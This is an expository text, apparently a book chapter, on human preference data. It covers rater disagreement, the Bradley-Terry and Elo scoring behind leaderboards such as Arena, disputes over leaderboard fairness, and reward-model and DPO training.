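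The calculation doesn't depend on why 30% of the judgements differ. Suppose that everyone has read both goldfish poems carefully, and 70% prefer the rhymed one while 30% prefer the freer one. A panel of five will still choose the rhymed poem 84% of the time, and a very large panel will almost always choose it. Since nobody made a mistake, the extra votes only make the label less likely to reflect the minority's preference, and training may then strengthen the majority's preference further.

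### Disagreements of taste

Zhang and colleagues tried to find out how often raters disagree for good reasons. From MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets that keep each rater's judgement, they selected the pairs on which raters preferred different answers, leaving out those where every preference was slight. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and looked for likely causes of the disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

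The most common cause of disagreement was length, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. Formatting was a cause in 20% and 32%. In about a fifth of the pairs, the prompt was unclear and the answers were based on different but reasonable readings of it. Raters also disagreed about refusals, including which of two refusals was better. Errors in an answer, which some raters may have missed or not minded, contributed to disagreement in 14% of the MultiPref sample and 24% of the HelpSteer2 sample.

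Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect personal preferences rather than mistakes. Their evidence makes this plausible, but they had to infer the causes from the texts. The recorded choice is the same whether a rater likes short answers or didn't bother to read the long one. When three of the researchers classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

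To learn whether preferences differ between groups, researchers need to know who gave each rating. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) therefore links the ratings of 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to detailed profiles. It concentrates on controversial subjects and questions of value. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the data to adapt models to individual people, describes how they were collected. Participants first described themselves, their values and how they wanted an AI to behave. They then wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider hid the scores, which ran from 1 to 100, so that people wouldn't fix on a number. Participants then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

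The participants came from 75 countries, including samples of 300 people each from Britain and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. These samples are large enough to compare British and American raters, but the other countries average about a dozen people each. People who do crowdwork in English may also differ from most others in their country.

### Pooled choices as an election

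Most reward models are trained only on the prompt, the outputs and the choice. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything else that affected the choice, such as who the rater was or which instructions they had. They prove that when there is hidden context, standard reward model training ranks outputs by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An output's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each output any score.

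The Borda winner can differ from the majority's favourite. Suppose a limerick is added to the two goldfish poems, and 60% of the raters like the rhymed couplets best, then the freer poem, then the limerick. The other 40% like the freer poem best, then the limerick, then the couplets. The couplets beat each other poem by 60% to 40%, so their average is 60%. The freer poem gets 40% against the couplets but 100% against the limerick, an average of 70%. The reward model will therefore score the freer poem highest, although most raters prefer the couplets.

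*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other one head to head. Here, though, the result is a reasonable compromise, since 40% of the raters ranked the couplets last and nobody ranked the freer poem last. A bigger problem is that the couplets would win if the limerick, which nobody ranked first, were removed. A tester can therefore change which output scores highest by changing which other outputs are in the comparison.

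The rule also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who like the couplets best pretended to like the freer poem least, the freer poem's average would fall to 40%, the limerick's would be 50%, and the couplets would win with 60%. Anonymous crowdworkers have little reason to do this, but users of a political chatbot might have one.

Simple choices also don't show how much the result matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college and learns from its users' choices. Most users are well off and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less often. This makes the answers slightly better for most users and much worse for those who can't afford college without the grant.

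The comparison with elections is limited because a language model can produce endless different outputs rather than a fixed list like an election's candidates, and the model changes as developers collect more choices.

### Ways to keep the minority's view

The simplest remedy is to stop reducing several judgements to one winner. If three of four raters prefer an answer, the reward model can learn from a target of 75% instead of 100%, called a soft label. Training on each rater's choice separately has the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues did this with MultiPref, the reward model became less confident, even about pairs where nobody opposed the majority, for which its average confidence in the winner fell from 79% to 67%. But it was no better at identifying the pairs that divided raters.

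Part of the problem is that a single score per output can't express disagreement, as with Thurstone's scale and the goldfish poems that split raters evenly. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict an average score and a spread for each answer. They then measured how often a model rated a pair that divided people as more divisive than a pair that didn't. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the single-score models were right 40% to 49% of the time. The models with a spread were right 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, and they predicted individual choices as well as the single-score models did. A model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings from 1 to 5 reached 65% on HelpSteer2, but it would still misjudge many pairs.

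A score with a spread can also make a model more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give such scores, using Anthropic's data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The spread was wide where these aims conflicted. Penalising answers with a wide spread made the reward model much less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Penalising spread isn't always desirable, however, because with poems it would favour whatever nobody objects to.

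Developers can also train separate reward models for different groups, or give one model information about the rater. This could keep the students who need the Pell Grant from being outvoted, if the developer knows that income matters and can collect enough judgements from them. It works less well for tastes that don't follow age or nationality, such as a preference for short answers. Asking each user may work better for those.

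Gu reports that Scale AI's rankings, for example, differed by users' continent, age and language. ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude for first place on other continents, with Gemini also tied for first in Africa and Oceania. ChatGPT led among users aged 30 to 50, tied with Claude among those aged 18 to 30, and tied with both Claude and Gemini among those over 50. Gemini did better with users of other languages than with English users.

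These findings come from the company's own announcement, which promotes its ranking over rival ones. Gu doesn't say how many votes came from each group, so some of the ties may only mean that a group cast too few votes to distinguish the models. In March 2026, the models in Scale AI's overall ranking each had between about 7,400 and 23,800 votes. If a group cast 5% of the votes, the model with the fewest would have about 370 from that group, and its win rate there would be uncertain by about ±5 percentage points.

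## Turning choices into scores and rankings

A leaderboard like Scale AI's turns thousands of choices between two answers into one score per model. Many leaderboards calculate these scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates the strength of all the competing models at once and accounts for which opponents each one faced. A plain win rate would overrate a model that happened to meet weak opponents.

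### Scores from a table of wins

Suppose raters compare three systems, A, B and C, 100 times per pair, in a forced choice:

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 75 | 25 |

The Bradley-Terry model gives each system a score, s, and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two scores:

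P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Systems with equal scores each win half the time. As one system's lead grows, its chance of winning gets closer to 100% but never reaches it. A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1, and so are B's odds against C. Under the model, these odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. In the table, A beats C 75% of the time, so no three scores can reproduce every result, and the analyst has to find the closest fit.

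The closest fit is the set of scores that makes the observed table most probable. Writing p_AB for the chance that A beats B, the probability of the table (leaving out a constant) is the likelihood:

L = p_AB^60 (1 − p_AB)^40 × p_BC^60 (1 − p_BC)^40 × p_AC^75 (1 − p_AC)^25

Setting the slopes of its logarithm to zero gives a simple rule: at the best scores, each system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A won 135 times, so

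100 p_AB + 100 p_AC = 135

Because A did exactly as well against B as B did against C, B lies halfway between the other two. With B at 0, A at s and C at −s, the equation becomes

1/(1 + e^−s) + 1/(1 + e^−2s) = 1.35

and s is about 0.494. With these scores, A should beat B 62% of the time and C 73% of the time, a compromise with the 60% and 75% in the table.

Adding 1,000 to all three scores would leave every difference, and so every predicted win rate, unchanged. The votes therefore can't determine the scores themselves, and the analyst has to fix one of them by decree. The voting site Arena gives an old open model, Mixtral-8x7B, a score of 1,114, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*. Its scale follows chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

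P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

On this scale A is about 86 points ahead of B. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%.

Scores reflect only differences between models, so a high score doesn't mean that people find a model's answers acceptable. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of unchanged models. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. The rise also appeared among repeat voters, tracked by an identifier based on network address, so newcomers alone can't explain it. Over the same period, the models on offer improved so much that a typical one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical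 one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes at the start and 20.6% at the end.

### Thurstone's curve and Elo's running updates

Thurstone's older method differs from Bradley-Terry mainly in the curve it uses to relate win rates to distances. He assumed that impressions vary along a bell curve, as in the model behind d-prime, so the same z function turns a win rate into a distance. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, which is easier to calculate with. A win rate of 60% gives a distance of 0.25 on Thurstone's scale and 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale, and 75% gives 0.67 and 1.10. The Bradley-Terry distance is about 1.6 times Thurstone's in both cases, so the choice of curve hardly affects a ranking. At 99% the ratio is nearly 2, so the methods differ mostly on pairs so unequal that few testers would collect votes on them.

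The Elo system, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, uses the logistic curve but doesn't fit all the results together. It changes both players' scores after every game:

new score = old score + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the change in score after each game. With K at 32, a player on 1200 who loses to one on 1000 drops 24 points, because the expected result was 0.76, while a win would have added only 8. The same games in a different order give different final scores, and recent games count for more.

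That makes sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but a language model with fixed weights stays the same, so its earliest votes are as informative as its latest. Arena began with Elo scores and then switched to Bradley-Terry, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, call better for statistical estimation. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, add that running updates don't converge to the true scores, while a fit to all the votes does, if true scores exist. People still often call Arena's scores "Elo".

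A study described in University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) found Bradley-Terry accurate only when every model had the same number of comparisons. With uneven numbers, a few good results could make a new model look stronger than it is. The most consistent method was Glicko, a rating system used in e-sports that also tracks how uncertain each score is.

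### Ties and cycles

The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't account for ties, so analysts have to decide how to handle them. If 100 comparisons between two models produced 30 wins for the first, 10 for the second and 60 ties, dropping the ties would give the first model a win rate of 75% and a lead of 191 points. Arena counts each tie as half a win for both sides, which would give a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 points.

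In a 1967 paper that Chiang and colleagues cite, the statisticians Rao and Kupper extended the model itself. They assumed that raters name a winner only when the difference they perceive passes a threshold t. If d is the first model's lead, then

P(first wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d − t))

P(second wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(−d − t))

and the remaining probability goes to ties. The same 100 votes give d ≈ 0.67, or 117 points, with t ≈ 1.52. Three reasonable treatments of identical votes thus produce leads of 70, 117 and 191 points, so scores from leaderboards with different tie rules aren't comparable.

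Giving each system a single score cannot represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60 votes to 40. Every system has won 100 of its 200 comparisons, so the fit gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for each pair, which is off by ten percentage points. More votes in the same proportions would make the analyst more certain of the equal scores without correcting the predictions. To detect the cycle, the analyst has to compare the predicted and observed win rates for each pair.

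Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every rater is careful and consistent. If a third of raters rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the last third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

In a cycle, the ranking also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compare A with B 200 times instead of 100 and nothing else changes, A rises to first place, about 14 points ahead of C, and B falls about 14 points behind C, because more of A's comparisons are now with the output it usually beats. Analysts can remove this effect by giving less weight to votes on frequent pairs, but all three scores would then be equal again and the cycle would still be hidden.

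### How Arena collects and weighs its votes

Arena began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research group LMSYS. In each comparison, which the site calls a battle, a visitor reads answers from two anonymous models and can keep chatting with both before voting for one of them, for "tie" or for "both are bad", according to Chiang and colleagues. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, and a filter removes conversations that mention a model or its maker. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and in June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes.

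Arena also chooses which models to compare. The rule in the 2024 paper favored pairs for which one more vote would reduce the uncertainty most. Uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so each additional vote reduces it by less, and a pair with 100 votes would be chosen about eight times as often as an otherwise similar pair with 400. In a simulation based on past votes, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates equally well, but only 5% more to estimate the scores.

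The rule for choosing which models appear has since changed. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, an earlier version of the site's rules, models with higher or more uncertain scores were more likely to appear. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, typically gives public models equal chances, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". The April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, listed extra battles for new and leading models as an example of such adjustments.

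Arena weights votes to keep its sampling choices from affecting the scores. In the 2024 method, each vote counts in inverse proportion to the chance that its pair of models would be sampled. Arena claims that this keeps the scores unbiased however it samples pairs. The claim is fair for uneven numbers of votes, but weighting can't correct for changes in who visits the site or what they ask.

Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval. Chiang and colleagues calculated it with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula isn't exactly right. When the formula is wrong, the interval describes the best-fitting score, so in the cycle above it would be narrow but surround a misleading number. Since November 2025, Arena has published two ranks for each model. The raw rank orders models by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst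 place that the intervals allow, and Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap.

Careless votes also shrink the gaps between models' scores. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students rejudge a sample of battles and check the facts, which took three to five minutes per battle. Arena's users had preferred GPT-4-Turbo to a small Llama 2 model 81% of the time, while the students preferred it 89% and 87% of the time. On Arena's scale, those rates correspond to leads of about 254, 370 and 329 points. Both groups put the same model first, but the leaderboard may understate the difference between models for readers who check the facts.

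### First and second place in October 2026

For the week of 5 to 11 October 2026, the Chinese news site IT之家 (2026) reported Arena's overall text ranking. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was first with 1525 points, ±9, from 4,892 votes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 1507, ±8, from 6,272 votes. The gap of 18 points means an expected win rate of

1 / (1 + 10^(−18/400)) ≈ 52.6%

A typical voter would therefore still prefer the second model's answer 47 times out of 100.

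Proving such a small difference with direct comparisons alone would take a lot of votes. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing 52.6% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.0259² ≈ 2,900

decisive votes between these two models. Gemini's 4,892 votes came from battles with many opponents, so the number of direct battles with Claude was almost certainly far smaller.

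The intervals nevertheless just fail to overlap, since the lower end of Gemini's is 1516 and the upper end of Claude's is 1515. If the two errors are independent, the gap is 18 ± 12 points, which excludes zero. The fit can separate the two models by using indirect evidence, because both presumably met many of the same opponents and some of those have very well-measured scores. Claude Opus 4.6, in third place, had 79,415 votes and an interval of only ±3. If the Bradley-Terry assumption holds, a new model's results against such opponents indicate its place on the scale. If there is a cycle among the top models, the direct win rate could differ from 52.6%, and only direct votes would reveal the difference.

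Second place is less certain than first. Based on the published figures, Gemini's rank spread contains only first place, while Claude's runs from second to at least ninth.

A single overall score also mixes different kinds of work. In the same week, Gemini was ninth in Arena's ranking for front-end web development with 1678 points, while Claude Opus 5.5, in a more powerful setting, was first with 1813. The 135-point gap means voters should prefer Claude's web pages about 69% of the time, a much larger difference than Gemini's lead in text. Arena also publishes rankings adjusted for writing style and for factual accuracy.

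### Publishing the best of many variants

All these calculations assume that a published score comes from a fair sample of votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (April 2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that some companies could get around this by testing many private variants of a model on Arena under code names and publishing only the one that scored highest.

Suppose 27 variants are equally good. Their measured scores will still differ by chance, and the company will tend to pick one that was lucky. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest of the 27 will average about 10 points above the true value. With a standard error of 10 points, the excess is about 20. The usual confidence interval doesn't allow for this, because it is calculated as if the winning variant were the only one tested.

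If the variants differ in quality, the company also gains by finding one that Arena's voters really do prefer. That variant's score can be accurate, but it may reflect how well the variant suits this particular audience, and a competitor that can submit only one version doesn't get the same help in choosing which one to submit.

Singh and colleagues sampled battles between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta on the main text leaderboard, shortly before the release of Llama 4. Including the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found 10 from Google on the main leaderboard and none from academic laboratories. In a small experiment, they also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.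 Most of the team worked at Cohere, a company that competes on Arena, as the paper discloses.

Arena replied that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose among noisy scores can gain an advantage from noise alone.

Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. The paper is inconsistent, since a summary puts the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points and the main text puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differ. Arena's own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible for luck alone. The best of 50 equal variants should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, so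 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, close to what the October intervals imply for Gemini. The much larger figures must include real differences between variants. Arena doesn't regard this as a distortion, because it thinks a good benchmark should help companies find their best model.

Arena also argued that the advantage from luck disappears as new votes arrive, and promised to mark some scores as provisional until a model had 2,000 new votes. But if Arena pools old and new votes, a model with 3,000 old votes would still have three fifths of that advantage after 2,000 new ones.

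The two sides disagree about whether the practice was secret. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and a post by LMSYS (2024) mentions "preview testing" with model providers. But Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly in future that every company may test several variants, so the earlier policy was probably not entirely clear. The current policy explicitly allows this, with no fixed limit. Companies may also withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena gives them the results privately. Singh and colleagues had instead asked for a published limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

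Zhang (2025), in *LMArena*, a company profile for an investment firm, notes that the Llama 4 model Meta released differed from the one that had done well on the leaderboard. Arena has tightened its rule for models it lists before their official release, and now requires written confirmation that the tested and released versions are identical.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

A company that tests more private variants also gets more battles, each of which gives it another prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Individual models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

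Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the total, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because of definitions. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and counts open-weight models separately. Together the two groups make up 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena responded to the criticism of uneven sampling by saying that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because users enjoy the site more that way.

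To test whether such data help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. They scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% on a general knowledge test, so the gain was specific to Arena's kind of prompt. Arena replied that a language model had judged the Arena-Hard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters. That objection is reasonable, though training on a site's prompts would probably help with its voters too. Some prompts also recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappearing word for word in January 2025.

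Retiring old models can also distort the ranking. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. The mix of prompts also changed over time, with the share in languages other than English rising from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A model retired early keeps the score it earned on the older mix of prompts. In the extreme case, two groups of models never meet, and the votes can't determine the distance between their scores. If one group wins every battle against the other, the best-fitting gap is infinite.

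### When a few votes change the order

Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-place model had lost to a model ranked below fortieth. Such upsets have the most influence because a vote changes a score more when the result is further from what was expected. A model that should win 90% of the time loses nearly twice as many points from a defeat as a model facing an equal.

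The researchers chose the most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The result mostly means that the two models were nearly tied. Close rankings in sport can be just as fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games also changed the top team. But the researchers also found leaderboards where one model was the sole leader even after allowing for confidence intervals, and removing a few votes was enough to end its sole lead. The most robust ranking they tested came from MT-bench, in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. Changing the leader there required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

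People can also add false votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) estimates from about 1.7 million past votes that a few hundred false ones could raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) puts the number at roughly a thousand for a site without bot protection or other defences. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this if someone can recognise a model by its answers. Both estimates come from offline simulations, so they don't show that anyone has rigged the real ranking. The second team worked with Arena's developers on defences, including logins and tests to keep out bots, which should make an attack much more expensive.

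Arena's founders had earlier tried to detect suspicious voters by comparing each person's votes with past votes on the same pairs of models. They tested the method on 25 normal users and 25 who had entered repetitive or meaningless prompts. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 14 people, 13 of them correctly, but missed the other 12 suspicious users.

### What Arena sells and where the votes go

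Arena became a company in 2025 and launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, that September. According to Arena's *FAQ*, it sells evaluations based on human feedback to businesses, AI laboratories and developers to help them improve their products. By June 2026 Arena reported annualised revenue of $100 million. Zhang sees a conflict of interest because Arena ranks the models of some of its customers. Even if Arena treats everyone equally, it has a financial reason to keep the largest laboratories satisfied.

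Developers get votes and conversations from Arena in several ways. Arena publishes some of them as open datasets. It also shares conversation data with companies that test unreleased models, and the stated purpose in its current policy is to help companies improve their models. In an earlier version, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised these companies the model's rating and samples of up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues point out that a company that runs its own model for the site can also see every prompt the model receives, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may not.

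The votes behind a public ranking can also be used to train the models it ranks. In October 2026 Arena announced that it had further trained existing image generators using five million of its own votes and explicit scoring criteria. It said that one of them, FLUX.2-dev, had reached second place on its live image leaderboard. Votes from the same site determined that rank, so the result is weaker evidence that people elsewhere would prefer the model's pictures.

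## Training a reward model and a generator on rater choices

A leaderboard bases each model's score on thousands of votes, but a reward model has to score individual outputs, most of which nobody has judged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares the data available in each case. Voters on Arena had compared 130 models about 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical reward-model dataset, each output appears in only one comparison. That is far too little data to estimate a separate score for every output, so a reward model calculates scores from the text, which lets it apply what it learns from one poem about a goldfish to others.

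### One choice and one update

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. They remove the last layer, which predicts the next word, and add one that returns a single number, r. When a rater has chosen one of two answers to a prompt, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). This is the Bradley-Terry formula again. The function σ turns the gap between the scores into a predicted chance that a rater makes this choice, and the loss is small when that chance was high.

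Suppose the chosen answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. The gradient, which determines how strongly this pair changes the scores, has a size of 1 − 0.62 = 0.38. If training could change the two scores directly, with a step size of 0.1, the chosen score would rise by 0.038 and the rejected score would fall by the same amount. The gap would grow to about 0.58 and the probability to 0.64. In practice, training changes the network's weights, so the scores of similar answers change too.

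If the rater had picked the other answer, the loss would have been 0.97 and the gradient 0.62, because unexpected choices have more effect. Careless clicks on easy pairs therefore have a large effect on training. If one answer leads by 4 points, a choice in its favour has a gradient of only 0.02, while a mistaken click on the other has one of 0.98. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of rater choices were random, since raters make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Under that assumption, the mistaken click's gradient drops to 0.24.

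### Strong preferences, rankings and ties

The basic loss ignores how strongly the rater preferred the winner. A developer with graded labels, such as those Meta collected for Llama 2, can subtract a margin m from the gap:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

With a margin of 0 for "slightly better" and 1 for "much better", a score gap of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.47 for the first label and 0.97 for the second. A "much better" pair needs a gap of 1.5 to bring its loss down to 0.47. The drawback is that a gap no longer translates directly into a win rate. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone discards the grades and reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

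Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers per prompt, which produces 6 to 36 pairs. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because the same answer could appear in up to eight pairs. The team then grouped the pairs from each ranking and averaged their losses. This improved accuracy on new comparisons, and the network had to process each answer only once.

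Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked raters to pick the best of four outputs. Their reward model gives each output a score r and a probability of being chosen proportional to e^r, so four equal scores mean 25% each. The raters' choices don't record how they would rank the other three outputs.

Soft labels cover ties and split votes. If μ is the first answer's share of the vote and p its predicted chance of winning, then

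loss = −μ log p − (1 − μ) log(1 − p)

Christiano and colleagues stored a tie as μ = 0.5 and left out pairs that the rater couldn't compare. A tie pulls the two scores together. If three out of four raters prefer the first answer, μ is 0.75 and the loss is lowest when the first answer scores log 3, or about 1.10, higher than the second. With a single undisputed vote, μ is 1 and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Only the other pairs in the data and the end of training limit the gap, which is one reason to train for few passes.

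### Four experiments from 2017 to 2022

In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues had raters compare clips of simulated robots and Atari games. With 700 choices per task, the resulting policies nearly matched policies trained on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 choices each. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the policy did better than one trained by a standard method on the game's own score. In Qbert, the policy never completed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The team ran each experiment with human raters only once, so some of these differences may be luck. At the United States minimum wage, 5,000 choices cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing.

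Ziegler and colleagues moved from robots to text, training a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For each style, about 5,000 choices of the best of four continuations were enough. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement.

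The same team used 60,000 choices to train models that summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit. However, the models had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the source 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Raters slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to the models' summaries. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and they could check a copied sentence quickly. Copying kept the summaries accurate for 29 of 30 news articles and 26 of 30 Reddit posts, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their raters had judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted.

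A year later, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this by working more closely with the raters. The researchers trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. They also collected comparisons in large batches instead of a continuous stream, which left more time for quality control. Raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of pairs.

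The dataset grew to 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on rater choices to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human-written summaries. A larger model trained on rater choices did better still. Part of the gain came from the trained models writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, raters still preferred this larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

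With InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to the many kinds of requests OpenAI's customers submitted. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3, and they preferred it 71% of the time to GPT-3 with well-chosen examples in its prompt. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% compared with 41%). The new training worsened results on some standard tests of reading and translation, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original training on ordinary text.

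Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their raters and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices of these held-out raters, compared with 72.4% for the raters in the training group. Two raters agreed with each other at about the same rate, so a reward model predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater's choice did.

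### Keeping the policy near its starting point

To keep the policy from drifting towards outputs that the reward model can't score reliably, the three language projects subtracted a KL penalty from the score. The training algorithm maximises the average of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy answers prompt x with y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model does. A larger β penalizes departures from the starting model more heavily. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 2.3β points, or 0.23 points when β is 0.1. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence between the two models.

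Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to judge only the style of a continuation, so they also needed the penalty to keep the policy close to the original model and its text coherent and on topic. For the cheerful style, they adjusted β during training to reach a divergence of 10. At that divergence, a typical continuation is about e^10, or 22,000, times as likely under the policy as under the original model. Each continuation has 24 tokens (words or pieces of words), so this makes each token about 1.5 times as likely as before.

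The policy with the highest average R has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

It keeps the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by e^(r/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. To see that nothing can do better, solve this equation for r and put the result into the formula for R. The average for one prompt becomes

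β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise.

Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because the sum runs over every text the model could write. Developers instead approach the best policy by trial and error. All three language projects used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. In a test task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling and compared it with their trained policies. After two million continuations, the policies were still well short of the optimum, but further training closed most of the gap.

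### Training on the pairs without a reward model

In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues published direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which turns the formula for the best policy around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

So every policy implies a reward: the more training has raised an answer's probability, the higher the answer's implied score. Z(x) is still unknown, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the reward-model loss gives

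loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

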